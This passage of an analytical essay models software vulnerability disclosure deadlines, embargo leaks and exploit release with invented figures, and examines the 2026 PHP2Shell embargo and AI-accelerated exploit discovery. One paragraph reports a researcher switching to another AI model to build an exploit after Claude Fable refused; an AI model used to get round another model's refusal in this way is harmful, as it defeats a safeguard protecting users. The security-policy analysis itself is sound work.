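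A much simpler version, with invented figures, shows what determines the best disclosure date. Suppose patching Parcel in t days costs the vendor 8100/t, so a patch in 90 days costs 90 and one in 45 days costs 180. Until the patch is released, users lose 1 a day before disclosure and 4 a day after it. The vendor bears a quarter of those losses through lost sales and reputation. Everyone installs the patch immediately. The coordinator wants to minimise the total loss, which is the cost of patching plus all the users' losses, including the quarter that falls on the vendor.

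With no deadline, the vendor minimises 8100/t + t/4. Waiting one more day saves it about 8100/t² and costs it 1/4. These amounts are equal at t = 180, so the vendor patches on day 180. The patch costs 45 and users lose 180, for a total of 225.

Disclosure raises the vendor's share of the losses from 1/4 to 1 a day. Setting 8100/t² equal to 1 gives t = 90. A vendor that has missed its deadline, or expects to, will therefore patch on day 90, and no deadline will make it patch sooner.

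| Deadline | Vendor patches on | Days between disclosure and patch | Total loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Day 0 | Day 90 | 90 | 450 |
| Day 30 | Day 90 | 60 | 360 |
| Day 60 | Day 90 | 30 | 270 |
| Day 90 | Day 90 | 0 | 180 |
| Day 120 | Day 120 | 0 | 187.5 |
| None | Day 180 | 0 | 225 |

The best deadline is day 90. A 60-day deadline does not speed up the fix and leaves users exposed for 30 days, which makes it worse than having no deadline. Setting the deadline 30 days too short adds 90 to the total loss, compared with 7.5 for setting it 30 days too long. A coordinator who is unsure how hard a flaw is to fix should therefore favour a later deadline.

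The best deadline in this game is the later of two dates: the day on which a vendor that bore all of its users' losses would patch, and the earliest day on which the threat of disclosure can make the real vendor patch. Here both are day 90. If the vendor instead bears only an eighth of the losses, perhaps because its customers have nowhere else to go, it patches on day 255 if left alone and on about day 127 at the earliest under threat. The best deadline then moves to day 127, and a 90-day deadline gives a total loss of 303, compared with 286 for no deadline. A stricter deadline for a vendor that bears less of the losses can therefore increase the total loss, because such a vendor also has less to fear from publication.

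Arora and colleagues extend their own model in two directions. In one, the vendor also chooses how good the patch is, and a longer protected period does not always produce a better patch. In the other, some users can protect themselves with a workaround, such as switching off the vulnerable feature. This can give the coordinator more leverage and lead it to shorten the period, although workarounds can also raise the total loss by harming the users who cannot apply them. In the invented game, workarounds reduce the coordinator's leverage instead. If they halve the losses after disclosure, the vendor has half as much to fear from it, and the best deadline moves from day 90 to day 127. A workaround is therefore a weaker argument for a short deadline than it first appears.

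### Cheaper fixes and leakier secrets

Now suppose that AI tools cut the cost of fixing to a ninth, so that a patch in t days costs 900/t. Without a deadline, the vendor patches on day 60, for a total loss of 75. A 90-day deadline therefore no longer has any effect. The best deadline is now 30 days, which leads the vendor to patch on day 30 and reduces the total loss to 60.

A higher chance of rediscovery raises users' losses before disclosure, because attackers are more likely to know about the flaw already. If those losses rise from 1 a day to 3 and the cost of fixing stays at its original value, the total loss is 360 with a 90-day deadline, 390 with 60 days and 420 with 30. Shortening the deadline adds less to the total loss than it did at 1 a day, but it is still worse, because the vendor cannot be pushed to patch before day 90.

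This matters for the policies that finders announced in November 2026. Anthropic cites both the greater chance of rediscovery and the help that models can now give in writing fixes. In this game, only easier fixing can justify moving the deadline from 90 days to 30. More frequent rediscovery makes the change less risky, but could justify it alone only if early publication let users protect themselves in ways the game leaves out.

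Fixing may not have become nine times faster overall. A model may write the patch for Parcel in an hour, but someone still has to check that the new version opens every old file, build it for each operating system and get it to customers. If those steps take most of the time, writing the patch nine times faster shortens the whole job only a little.

### Users who do not update and attackers who choose

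In the models so far, everyone installs the patch on the day it appears. In Choi, Fershtman and Gandal's *Network Security* (2010), some users do not install it, and its release puts them at greater risk. Users differ much more in how badly an attack would hurt them than in how much trouble it is to install an update, so those an attack would hurt most install the patch and the rest do not. In this model, mandatory disclosure does not necessarily make users as a whole better off.

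In the invented game, suppose a fifth of Parcel's users take another 100 days to install the patch. Together they lose 0.2 × 4 × 100 = 80 whenever the patch comes out, so this loss doesn't change the best deadline. It does count against revealing the flaw at all, and it gives the finder a reason to hold back the technical details after the patch is out. If holding them back for 30 days halves the late installers' losses during that time, the total loss falls by 12.

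Canann (2019), in *Essays in Applied and Computational Game Theory*, adds an attacker who, once a patch is out, can choose to use it at no cost to attack people who have not installed it, pay to search for an unknown flaw, or give up. If the vendor never releases patches, the attacker can only search or give up. The vendor cares only about its users, so it needs no deadline, and the question is whether it should release patches at all.

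The answer depends mainly on the cost of searching:

- If searching costs more than an attacker can expect to gain, silence is best. The attacker gives up when there is no patch to study, so releasing one creates attacks that would not otherwise have happened.
- At a middling cost, the attacker searches when there is no patch but prefers to exploit a patch when there is one. Releasing it is worthwhile if the expected losses from unknown flaws are greater than the losses of people who do not update plus the trouble taken by those who do.
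- If searching is cheap, the attacker may mix the two methods. When attackers concentrate on the patch, more people install it, so searching becomes attractive again.

Canann works through a case of cheap searching with three users, who value the software at 0.5, 1 and 1.5 and would lose 0.25, 0.5 and 0.75 in an attack. Installing the update costs each of them 1. In equilibrium, the attacker exploits the patch two-thirds of the time and searches the rest. The first user never updates, the second updates three-quarters of the time and the third always does. From these figures, the users' total payoff is 0.75 under silence and 0 once a patch is out. Silence gives the higher total largely because an update costs as much as the software is worth to the middle user. That assumption would seem odd for automatic updates that install overnight.

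Canann says in the summary that disclosure can be best only when searching for flaws takes little effort, although the theorem for moderate effort allows it there too. In 2019, Canann thought searching was starting to take more effort and concluded that policy should move away from disclosure. AI has since reduced the effort, so the same model now supports moving towards disclosure.

WannaCry is one of the weaker real cases Canann cites, because attackers did not need Microsoft's patch to learn of the flaw. It infected more than 300,000 machines in May 2017, two months after Microsoft released the patch that would have stopped it, but it used a stolen NSA exploit that the Shadow Brokers had published. Withholding the patch would have left everybody exposed. The Equifax breach, in which attackers stole the data of 145.5 million Americans, fits the argument better. The attackers broke in between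 May and July 2017 through a flaw in Apache Struts, a toolkit for building websites, and a patch for that flaw had been available since 7 March. Canann also cites earlier work by Arora, Nandkumar and Telang, who found that releasing patches tends to increase the number of attacks.

### One deadline for several vendors

If other companies have copied Parcel's code, a single publication date has to apply to all of them. In a 2007 paper on the efficiency of disclosure mechanisms, Cavusoglu, Cavusoglu and Raghunathan found that a coordinator cannot always get every vendor to produce a patch. When the best policy does get a patch from each of them, the common deadline falls between the dates the coordinator would have set for the vendors separately, so adding a vendor does not always lengthen the deadline.

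The invented figures give the same pattern. Parcel's vendor has the original costs and needs 90 days. A second vendor can fix the flaw at a ninth of the cost, so its best deadline is 30 days. If their users have equal amounts at stake, the best common deadline is 90 days. The second vendor will patch on day 60 without pressure from a deadline, and its users lose only a little from the longer deadline. But if the second vendor's costs and its users' losses are both twenty times as large, the best common deadline is about 33 days. Parcel's users are then exposed for 57 days for the sake of a larger group. These figures assume that attackers learn nothing about the unpatched product from the first patch.

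Cavusoglu and colleagues also found that warning selected users before a patch is ready does not always reduce the total loss. A hospital that gets a private warning about Parcel can block compressed files, but users who aren't warned get no such protection, and each additional person who knows about the flaw could leak it.

### How much faster vendors patch

The deadline game assumes that vendors respond to disclosure. *An Empirical Analysis of Software Vendors' Patch Release Behavior* (2010) tested this with records from CERT/CC and SecurityFocus, which ran Bugtraq. It found that a vendor that had not yet released a patch was nearly two and a half times as likely to do so at any given moment after disclosure as before it. For a vendor with a 1% chance of releasing its patch on any given day, that increase would cut the average wait from 100 days to about 40.

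The study also found that vendors patched severe flaws faster and that open-source vendors were quicker than closed-source ones. Vendors responded more slowly when someone other than CERT/CC disclosed the flaw, which suggests that the discloser's standing affects how quickly vendors respond, as does the disclosure itself.

This is good evidence that publication makes vendors patch faster, but weaker evidence about the effect of deadlines. A vendor that rushes out a patch on day 44 to beat a 45-day deadline has patched before disclosure. A comparison of patching before and after disclosure treats that patch as if the vendor had been under no pressure, so the study may understate the effect of the threat. Other biases work in the opposite direction. If attackers start using a flaw, somebody is likely to publish it and the vendor is likely to hurry, and the comparison will attribute the effect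 of the attacks to publication. Nobody assigned flaws to early or late disclosure at random. The records also predate Project Zero, and vendors that now expect a deadline with every report may respond less to any one deadline.

### Current policies

CERT/CC has long disclosed vulnerabilities 45 days after it first contacts the vendor, whether or not a patch exists. It can move the date in special cases, such as when attackers are already using the flaw or when fixing it requires a change to a technical standard.

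Project Zero has kept its 90-day deadline but repeatedly changed the rules around it. ITPro's *Google’s Project Zero rolls out automatic 90-day disclosures* describes a 2020 trial in which the team published details at 90 days by default, even when the vendor had fixed the flaw sooner. The team wanted more thorough patches and wider installation as well as speed. Vendors had a reason to finish early, because a patch on day 20 gave users 70 days to install it before the details came out, while a patch on day 85 gave them only five.

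The next version removed that difference. From 2021, if a vendor met the 90-day deadline, Project Zero waited another 30 days before publishing the details. ITPro's *Google's Project Zero trials 120 day disclosure window for new software flaws* describes this as extra time for businesses to apply patches. Anderson's *Google Project Zero Adds 30-Day Grace Period to Vulnerability Disclosure Policy* quotes Tim Willis, who manages the team's security engineers, as saying that the new model would "decouple time to patch from patch adoption time". A vendor that missed the deadline did not get the extra 30 days, so its delay still put its users at risk.

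The early notices that Project Zero introduced in July 2025 address a delay that neither period fully covers. Much of the team's work is on chips and the software that controls them. A chip maker may have a fix ready before phone makers have built it into their own updates, a delay Willis calls the "upstream patch gap". If a phone maker takes 60 days to pass on a fix, the 30 days of grace cover half of the wait. With a notice in the first week, the phone maker knows to ask the chip maker what is coming. The trial also included Big Sleep, Google's AI system for finding flaws. Willis conceded that the notices could bring unwelcome attention to vendors with nobody downstream, but said that such vendors now accounted for a minority of the team's reports.

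Schneier (2025), in *Google Project Zero Changes Its Disclosure Policy*, liked the extra pressure on vendors but worried that a notice with no indication of severity could cause needless panic. Two recent entries on Google Project Zero's list name Apple's Image Frameworks, without enough information to tell whether to worry. Schneier also pointed out that Google is not neutral, since it benefits when people lose confidence in its competitors' products. A reader, Ian McKellar, replied that half of the listed flaws were in Google's own products.

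The rivalry makes the threat to publish more believable. Dunn's threat was hard to believe because publishing an unpatched flaw would hurt the users she wanted to protect. A finder that gains from embarrassing the vendor has more reason to publish, so Apple has good reason to take Google's deadlines seriously. The threat is least believable when Project Zero reports a flaw to Google itself, so treating Google like any other vendor is important for the policy as well as for appearances.

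Besides changing its 90-day deadline, Anthropic will aim to bring in an outside coordinator if a maintainer has not replied after 15 days, down from 30. It will publish full technical details 30 days after a patch is available, instead of 45. Flaws that attackers are already using keep their seven-day deadline. Keeping these flaws secret protects users from fewer people, because some attackers already know about them, and publishing early at least lets users defend themselves.

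Setting a deadline of 30 days for serious flaws and 45 for others also makes sense in the deadline game, where the best deadline is inversely proportional to the square root of users' daily losses. If those losses are four times as large, both before and after disclosure, the best deadline is half as long. A ratio of 45 to 30 would be right if serious flaws caused a little over twice the daily losses of other flaws, and the real difference is probably larger. But a serious flaw can also be harder to fix, which makes the best deadline longer.

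Anthropic makes exceptions for flaws that are hard to fix quickly, and will work out a timetable with the vendor. Flaws in critical infrastructure can take a long time to patch, and flaws in a shared technical specification require many parties to agree on a change. The shorter deadlines also do not apply to findings that no human has reviewed, such as those from OSS Scanner, Anthropic's free service that scans open-source projects whose maintainers have signed up.

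### Volunteers and missed deadlines

A 30-day deadline is hardest on volunteers who maintain widely used open-source software. Suppose fixing Parcel costs such a maintainer four times the original figure, with everything else unchanged. The maintainer would patch on day 360 with no deadline and on day 180 under threat. With a 30-day deadline, the patch still comes on day 180, after 150 days of exposure. The total loss is 810, against 450 with no deadline and 360 with a deadline of 180 days. A real volunteer might also abandon the project, which this game does not allow.

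Finders can change those figures by helping with the repair. Anthropic says it will continue to send guidance with each report, along with a patch or temporary protection where possible, and will agree on a manageable pace before sending many findings to one project. It also offers eligible maintainers six months of free access to its models. If a ready-made patch reduces the volunteer's burden to that of the cheap-fix case, 30 days is the right deadline and the total loss falls to 60. The size of that difference suggests treating the deadline and the help as a single policy. Anthropic's 30-day deadline would do harm if a finder copied it but sent only a crash report.

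The pace of reporting also matters, because a single maintainer who gets ten reports in a week cannot fix them all in parallel, and each report delays the fixes for the others. A finder with a fast AI model could therefore set deadlines that are each reasonable alone but impossible to meet together.

Anthropic's announcement also shows that it missed some of its old deadlines, leaving serious flaws unpublished more than 90 days after reporting them. It gave the maintainers another 30 days, after which it will publish. The extension may well have been good for users, but it also teaches vendors that a deadline may not be kept. If Parcel's vendor thinks the finder has only a 50% chance of keeping to a 90-day deadline, then in the original game it would plan to patch on about day 114. If the vendor is right about the odds, the expected total loss is 221, hardly better than the 225 with no deadline.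 Publishing the overdue reports when the 30 days end would make the new limit more credible than announcing it did.

### Recognising a bad deadline

A deadline is probably too short if vendors keep missing it by similar margins. Vendors who try and fail to meet it will also ask for extensions, or rush out patches that they soon have to replace. In the worst cases, attacks begin after the finder publishes and before the patch arrives. One such attack may be bad luck, but a finder who regularly publishes before a patch is ready is exposing users without getting faster patches.

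A deadline that is too long is harder to spot, because a vendor that patches on day 89 of 90 looks as if it needed the time, even if it could have patched sooner. In the invented game, vendors patch exactly on the deadline whether it is the best one of 90 days or a slack one of 120. Attackers or other finders discovering the same flaw during the wait is better evidence that the deadline is too long. If patches nearly always arrive weeks early, the deadline is no longer affecting when vendors patch.

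The surest way to test whether a deadline affects when vendors patch is to change it and see whether patch times change too. Project Zero plans to cut its deadline to 60 days and then, almost a year later, to 30, which gives the team time to find out whether vendors that used to patch on day 85 now patch on day 55. If they still take 85 days, the team will have a strong reason not to go to 30. Anthropic is making its cut in one step, but it has a shorter deadline for serious flaws than for others, so flaws just above the threshold for "serious" can be compared with those just below it. If the first group gets patches around day 29 and the second around day 44, the deadlines are determining when vendors patch. If both take 50 days, the shorter deadline mainly gives attackers two more weeks to exploit disclosed flaws before they are patched.

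## Keeping a flaw secret while many parties prepare the fix

A deadline gives the vendor time only if the flaw stays secret until then. It probably will as long as Dunn and a few engineers at Parcel's maker are the only people who know. But suppose a hundred other companies build Parcel's code into their own products. Each has to adapt the patch, test it and deliver it to customers. If the maker releases its patch before they are ready, attackers can study it while those customers have nothing to install. To avoid this, the maker can tell the companies early, under an embargo. Each company that joins can protect more users, but it may also leak the secret.

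### How many companies to tell

If each of 50 members independently has a 1% chance of leaking, the probability that the flaw stays secret is 0.99^50, or about 0.61. With 100 members, the probability is about 0.37.

The larger group may still be the better choice. Suppose members' customers can install a patch on publication day if nobody has leaked the flaw, and all other users have to wait. The expected share of users protected that day is then the share that members serve, multiplied by the probability that nobody leaks it.

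| Companies told | Chance that the secret survives | Users protected if all 100 companies are the same size | Users protected if the ten largest serve 80% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.90 | 9% | 72% |
| 50 | 0.61 | 30% | 54% |
| 100 | 0.37 | 37% | 37% |

If 100 companies of equal size each have a 1% chance of leaking the flaw, the maker should tell all of them, even though the embargo will fail nearly two times in three. If ten of the companies serve most users, telling the other ninety halves the expected share of users protected. At this level of risk, telling another company is worthwhile only if it serves more than about 1% as many users as all the companies already told. This rule is a little too strict, because companies that have begun preparing a fix can still finish sooner after a leak.

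The risk also grows with time. Suppose the 1% is each company's chance of leaking the secret in a given week. The probability that a hundred companies keep it for four weeks is then only 0.02. If the maker tells the ten largest at the start and the other ninety three days before publication, the probability rises to 0.45. Three days may be enough for a company that only repackages the patch, but too few for one that has to rewrite it for an old version.

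### The temptation to go first

A member can also break the embargo on purpose by giving its own customers the patch early. In the example below, which uses invented figures, companies A and B each choose whether to wait. The numbers are ratings of the harm to A's customers, then B's, so lower is better.

| | B waits | B releases early |
|---|---|---|
| A waits | 2, 2 | 6, 1 |
| A releases early | 1, 6 | 4, 4 |

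Waiting does some harm because attackers may already know about the flaw. A company that releases its patch alone protects its own customers sooner, but attackers can study the patch to find the flaw and exploit it against everyone else's customers. If two companies both release early, neither has time to test properly. Yet each company's customers are better off if it releases early, whatever the other company does. This is a prisoner's dilemma, like the stockpiling game between states.

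Companies that share embargoes usually expect to share more of them, which makes cooperation easier. If A releases early, it reduces its customers' loss by 1 in the current embargo. But if other vendors then leave A out of later embargoes, its customers lose 6 each time instead of 2. That threat keeps A waiting as long as the chance of another embargo after each one is above 20%.

But exclusion cannot deter accidents, and members cannot exclude a leaker they cannot identify. It also hurts the offender's customers, so a vendor that cares about all users will be tempted to forgive the offender. A member that can find flaws itself has less to lose from exclusion. If A would find half of them in time anyway, the chance of another embargo has to be above a third for the threat to deter A. Rumours make breaking the embargo more tempting, because if A expects B to release tonight, releasing first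 saves A's customers 2 instead of 1.

### The PHP flaws

All of these problems arose in October 2026 with two flaws in PHP, a programming language that by some estimates runs more than 70% of websites. The flaws, nicknamed PHP2Shell, could let an attacker without a password run commands on a server. The PHP Foundation's *Today's PHP Security Release, and How We're Strengthening PHP Security* (2026) describes the first. If a request hit PHP's memory limit at the wrong moment, PHP could leave half-prepared data behind and later treat it as valid.

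One of the flaws dates back to 2024, when PHP had its first outside security audit in several years. Greig (2026), in *PHP says AI review of critical bugs first sparked alarm in August*, quotes the Foundation as explaining that the flaw went unfixed because nobody knew of a way to run code with it, and the possible repairs risked breaking existing programs or required changes to many third-party extensions. The security team worked by consensus and could not agree on a repair, so work stalled and restarted for months. The team's low estimate of the danger depended on what people could do with the flaw in 2024.

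In 2026 the Foundation got PHP into Patch the Planet, an OpenAI programme that gives open-source projects access to its restricted security models. Calif, a security firm, began an audit. According to *Volker Dusch on the PHP RCE Vulnerabilities and Disclosure* (Barnes, 2026), Calif soon emailed Dusch, an engineer working with PHP's security team, to ask for an urgent meeting because it had a minimal working exploit. Calif submitted its report on 11 August.

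Wiz, another security firm, found the first flaw on 19 August. According to the timeline in Willison (2026), Wiz had working attacks against Drupal and WordPress, two widely used systems for building websites, within two days, and reported the flaw to PHP on 24 August. OpenAI's *Patch the Planet* describes Wiz's discovery as independent, but both firms used the same OpenAI model, GPT-5.6 Sol. The eight-day gap is therefore better evidence of how soon another user of that model would find the flaw than of how soon anyone else would.

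The preparation took weeks. PHP's maintainers wrote the fixes, distributors received them in advance to build their own packages, and firms such as Cloudflare, which filters traffic for many websites, helped prepare protections. Krazit (2026) explains in *How the security community found the PHP flaws* that the companies wanted patches to be available at the moment of disclosure because AI models can quickly turn a new flaw into an exploit. The patches came 71 days after Calif's report, which is within a 90-day deadline but longer than the 60 days that Project Zero will allow from February 2027.

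The secret began to leak in the final days, when the two flaws' catalogue numbers appeared on forums and social media at about 15:00 UTC on Tuesday 20 October. The posts gave a wrong release time and an exaggerated severity score but no technical details. Tom's Hardware's *Devastated forum user who accidentally broke the PHP news embargo comes clean* reports that the person responsible did not know of any restriction. A member's chance of leaking therefore has to include leaks by anyone who might hear the news from that member, including people who never agreed to keep it secret.

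The PHP project responded by publishing a warning at 19:30 and bringing the release forward a day, to 14:00 on 21 October. About half an hour after the warning, Calif mistakenly published a video of its exploit working against several targets. Calif deleted the video, but copies spread, and the Foundation believes these copies sped up other people's work on exploits.

At 07:41 the next morning, Chainguard, a firm that supplies ready-built software images, published images containing the fix. The other members waited for the official release, which came more than six hours later. A threat of exclusion could have prevented this breach, but not the other two.

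Amazon recorded an exploitation attempt four days before the patches were released, and Cloudflare also saw attempts, according to InfoQ's *PHP Patches Two Critical RCE Flaws That Were Already Under Attack* (2026). The PHP security team had found no working exploit in circulation by the time of the release.

Even a perfect embargo would have left many servers exposed, because the patches cover only PHP 8.2 and later. VirusTotal, a service that analyses suspicious files and websites, found 5.1 million internet addresses running PHP, at least 758,000 of them on versions that no longer receive updates. Cisco's Talos security group estimated that about half of the vulnerable systems might never get a patch.

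### Chainguard's six hours

Chainguard's chief executive, Dan Lorenc, defended the early release on LinkedIn. *Chainguard Broke the php2shell Embargo* (Barnes, 2026) gives his account. On 16 October one of the original researchers told Chainguard that something was coming in PHP. That night the firm found the flaw itself, using its own tools and a leading AI model with a basic prompt. It received the full details the next day and helped test the fixes. Lorenc says that by Tuesday night several other vendors in the group had confirmed exploits "in the wild", meaning real attacks.

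Lorenc gives three reasons for releasing: how easily Chainguard had found and exploited the flaw, how much was already public, and the evidence of attacks. He says the guidelines for coordinated disclosure allow early release once such evidence exists. He also says that he told the group immediately and that anyone, not only Chainguard's customers, could use the images.

Nils Adermann, a board member of the PHP Foundation who says he wrote its statement, replied that there were no confirmed exploits. Members had reported only "people probing, trying to exploit". He also says that Chainguard acted without communicating with the PHP team. The Foundation's main complaint is that attackers could reverse-engineer the fix while every other PHP user was still waiting for it. Barnes adds that somebody is always probing, so an embargo that ends at the first probe would never last. Adermann counted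 close to 100 vendors taking part, most of which had no say in the decision.

Some invented figures show how sure Chainguard needed to be that attackers already had a working exploit. Suppose 1% of PHP servers could install its images during the six hours. If attackers already had an exploit, the early release protected that 1%. If they didn't, it gave them a chance, say 10%, of building one from the images and using it on the other 99%. The release then does more good than harm only if the probability that attackers already had an exploit is above about 91%. If 5% of servers could switch to the images in time, the threshold falls to about 66%. It also depends on Lorenc's point about how much had already leaked. If the images raised the attackers' chance by only one percentage point, the threshold would be about 50%, even with 1% of servers protected.

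By this reasoning, reports of probing were weak grounds for disclosing early. Chainguard's own quick discovery was better evidence that attackers had an exploit, but the PHP team also had that evidence, and it kept reviewing the embargo and chose to wait.

The exception Lorenc relied on is risky if each member can apply it alone, because the most nervous member then sets the release date. If each of 100 members has a 1% chance of wrongly deciding that attacks have begun, there is a 63% chance that at least one will. Embargoes need an exception for real attacks, but one named person or team should decide when it applies.

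The alarm became controversial. On 21 October companies and governments took hundreds of websites offline, and in December Irei (2026), in *PHP2Shell postmortem*, asked whether the episode had been a "real emergency or mass hysteria". A lack of successful attacks would not answer this, because it could result from either a false alarm or a successful defence. The servers that were never patched offer a better test. If hundreds of thousands of them stayed online for weeks unharmed, the flaws were probably hard to use outside a demonstration. A fair comparison would exclude servers protected by filters such as Cloudflare's.

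That result would not prove the decision wrong. On 21 October, operators knew that at least two security firms had working exploits and that a video of one was circulating. If a site can close for a day with little disruption, a small chance of losing control of the server justifies closing it. Only a higher chance would justify closing a hospital's booking system.

### When a rumour is enough

Chainguard found the PHP flaw after hearing only that something was coming. In August 2026 Anil Madhavapeddy, a Cambridge computer scientist who helps maintain the programming language OCaml, argued that attackers can now do the same.

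His example was a flaw in an OCaml library for web servers. According to OCaml's *OSEC-2026-16* (2026), the library tidied up a requested address before decoding it. An attacker could write the slashes in a coded form that survived the tidying to request files outside the public folder. Someone reported the flaw on 11 August, a proposed fix appeared in public on the 14th, and the fixed version came out on the 20th. Willison (2026) relates that within about ten minutes of the patch going up for discussion, Madhavapeddy's website was receiving requests that tried the same trick. He concluded that automated systems were monitoring public code.

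He then gave his own AI agents a rough idea of the flaw, and they found a way to exploit it. He used DeepSeek V4 Pro because Claude Fable refused the task. He concluded that "just the rumour of a security issue seems enough" for attackers, and that open-source projects will have to change how they respond (quoted in Schneier, 2026, *AIs Compress Exploit Timeline*).

This is a single flaw of a simple, familiar kind, and Madhavapeddy knew it existed and roughly what it was. The PHP case is mixed evidence. Chainguard needed only a hint and one night, but it is a security firm with its own tools. The release came 23 hours after the catalogue numbers leaked, and the security team saw no working exploit in that time, even though Calif's video was circulating. Attackers who had one might have kept it private.

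If Madhavapeddy is right, at least about easier flaws, an embargo has to prevent hints as well as full leaks. Suppose each of 100 members has a 1% chance of leaking the details and a 3% chance of revealing a hint. If a hint is enough to find the flaw, the chance that the secret survives falls from 37% to 5%. Early notices like Project Zero's also become riskier, though a notice that names only a large product gives an agent less information than Madhavapeddy gave his.

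Open-source projects have a further difficulty because they often write and discuss their fixes in public, whereas a company with private code doesn't reveal its fix until it ships the patch. In *vulnerability embargos are dead*, Jericho (2026) describes an embargo on a Linux flaw that failed in May 2026. A researcher noticed the public fix, which others had already spotted, and published the flaw under a new name.

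Projects can develop fixes in private, with fewer reviewers, or shorten the time between a public fix and a release. Madhavapeddy favours faster patching and releases, according to InfoQ's *AI Agents Are Disrupting Open Source Security Disclosure* (2026). In his example, attackers had six days to use the public fix against people who had no new version to install. A release within a day would have removed most of that exposure.

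Some maintainers would go further. On a security mailing list in April 2026, Jeremy Stanley wondered whether to assume that others could easily find any flaw reported through AI-assisted research, and to stop embargoing such flaws. Jacob Bachmeyer agreed that they should count as already public. Tarreau (2026), in *Coordinated Disclosure in the LLM Age*, replied that he increasingly treated them that way.

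Stanley (2026) ended up less certain of the claim. He wrote that public AI services are slow and expensive, so it may mean only that somebody with enough time and money can find anything. He would still advise colleagues to avoid embargoes unless necessary, and to be careful about using shared AI services to write fixes for secret flaws.

Bachmeyer's rule works best for a flaw like the OCaml one, which a few people can fix in days. The PHP repair took ten weeks and had to pass through many distributors. Publishing in August would have left nearly every PHP site exposed with no patch, which would have been justified only if attackers were very likely to find the flaw anyway.

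The number of reports also limits how many embargoes a project can run. Nick Craig-Wood, who maintains the file-copying tool rclone, received about 20 security reports through GitHub in the project's first ten years and more than 40 in a single month of 2026. About three-quarters of them contained something worth examining. Lorenc says Chainguard deals with hundreds of disclosures a day. Negotiating a shared release date for each would be impossible, so projects will have to reserve embargoes for flaws that many companies need time to fix.

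### Who hears first

OpenAI proposed a process for such flaws on the day of the PHP release, and said it expected discoveries of this kind to increase sharply in the coming months. Zorz (2026), in *AI-found bugs are expected to rise*, sets out its five stages:

1. Maintainers, researchers and technical partners confirm the flaw, judge its impact, and build and test a fix. They also use leading AI models to look for ways around the fix and for related flaws.
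2. Affected organisations get a head start. A distributor might adapt the fix for an older version, and a security vendor might write filters to block attacks.
3. Responders bring in governments. For PHP, these included the White House and CISA, the American cybersecurity agency.
4. Once the fix and the plans for disclosure are settled, maintainers tell more distributors, providers and operators.
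5. After the patch comes out, responders publish guidance and help operators install it.

Early access depends on how far an organisation protects others, how long it needs to prepare, and whether it can handle sensitive information. Comparable organisations should face the same criteria, and maintainers make the final decision. Each participant receives only the information it needs for its work, which may be a list of warning signs or a working exploit.

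In the embargo arithmetic, these criteria correspond to the number of users a newcomer protects, how early it has to join and how likely it is to leak. Telling most companies late also raised the secret's chance of surviving from 0.02 to 0.45. The third stage, when governments are told, fits the criteria less well. Governments can warn essential services, but some of their agencies might prefer to use the flaw, and under the plan they hear of it before many of the distributors who need to fix it.

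Under the plan, responders reconsider the timing if attacks begin, the secret leaks, a public patch gives the flaw away, or slow repairs increase the danger to users. Chainguard and the PHP team disagreed about whether attacks had begun, so the plan will prevent another dispute like this only if members also accept who decides that. Members can judge how seriously to take the threat of exclusion by whether vendors include Chainguard in the next large embargo.

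OpenAI has asked for advice on how long embargoes should last and how to weigh the benefits of telling many parties early against the risk of leaks. It has also asked whether governments or operators should ever use a flaw to patch machines they own or manage but have been locked out of. This could reach some servers that no embargo protects, but it would mean running an exploit on a live system.

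Red Hat, which distributes Linux to businesses, defends the older approach. In *Responsible disclosure in the age of Vulnpocalypse*, Fox (2026) argues that AI's speed does not remove the need for a process based on people and trust. Red Hat has an interest in this view because distributors are among those who benefit most from early notice. But the argument is sound for flaws like PHP's, where no company could have protected most users alone. It is also compatible with Madhavapeddy's argument if members trust one another enough to keep embargoes small and short.

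An embargo has probably included too many people if hints keep coming from those who joined late or had little to prepare. Large groups of users with no package to install on publication day suggest that it included too few people or told them too late. InfoQ reports that operators spent 21 October working out whether they ran PHP, where to get the fixed version and how to tell when it had arrived. Early notice to a few more hosting companies might have helped operators find the fixed version. To know whether they ran PHP, operators needed an inventory of their own software before anyone found the flaw.

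## Releasing exploit code and attack tools

Suppose the embargo holds, Parcel's patch comes out, and Dunn publishes a description of the flaw. She still has a working exploit. She has already told users that they need the patch, so publishing the exploit is a separate decision that depends on what the code adds.

### What the code adds

Defenders mainly use exploits for testing. The hospital's staff can run the exploit to find vulnerable machines, including those where other programs contain copies of Parcel's code, and run it again after the update to check that the patch worked. People who write detection rules can test them against a real attack. A manager who has put off the update for a month may approve it after seeing someone take over a test machine.

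It might take Dunn three weeks to turn a file that crashes Parcel into one that reliably runs commands. Her code would save an equally skilled attacker those three weeks. It would help a less skilled attacker even more, because he could not have written the exploit himself.

Dunn can give defenders much of the benefit by releasing only the file that crashes Parcel. Defenders can use it to find vulnerable machines and check the patch, while attackers would still have to do most of the work of building an exploit. But the file does not show what a real attack looks like, and a crash is less likely than a working exploit to alarm a manager. Dunn could also send the full exploit privately to a few firms that write detection rules, though it might leak.

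### Before, with or after the patch

An invented example shows how much the release date matters. Users take 30 days on average to install the patch, and the share still exposed after t days is e^(−t/30). Skilled attackers need 20 days to build an exploit from the patch, and then do 1 unit of harm a day multiplied by the share of users still exposed. If Dunn publishes her code, less skilled attackers join in and raise the rate to 3 units. Her code also helps defenders, so users still exposed when she publishes it take another 25 days on average to install the patch, instead of 30.

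| When Dunn publishes her code | Total harm |
|---|---|
| 10 days before the patch | 105 |
| With the patch | 75 |
| 30 days after the patch | 32 |
| 90 days after the patch | 18 |
| Never | 15 |

Releasing the code with the patch would have to cut the average time users take to install the patch from 30 days to about five to do no more harm than never releasing it. Delaying the release until 90 days after the patch removes nearly all of the extra harm, because only 5% of users are still exposed by then. What students, testers and other programmers learn from the code could easily outweigh the small harm that remains.

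Releasing the code before the patch is the worst option here. Dunn can push the vendor to hurry by announcing the flaw without the code, and she can show a doubtful vendor the exploit in private. The case for early release is stronger if many attackers already have an exploit, because her code then helps them little.

Ninety days is only "well after" the patch if users install it fairly quickly. Poireault (2026), in *Exploited Flaws Typically Take Three Months to Patch, Moody’s Finds*, gives a median patching time of 87 days for flaws that attackers are known to have exploited. If Parcel's users were that slow, nearly four-fifths would still be exposed after 30 days and about half after 90. Dunn should therefore choose her date based on how many people have updated.

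### What happens to attacks after publication

The threefold rise in the example is an assumption. Bilge and Dumitras (2012), in *Before We Knew It*, measured something close to it with records from Symantec, the antivirus company where they worked. They took malicious files that Symantec had linked to known flaws and searched the download histories of 11 million computers for each file's first appearance. For 18 flaws, the files circulated for an average of 312 days before anyone disclosed the flaw. Of these 18 early attacks, 15 reached fewer than 1,000 computers in the sample. After disclosure, the number of attacks rose by a factor of between 2 and 100,000.

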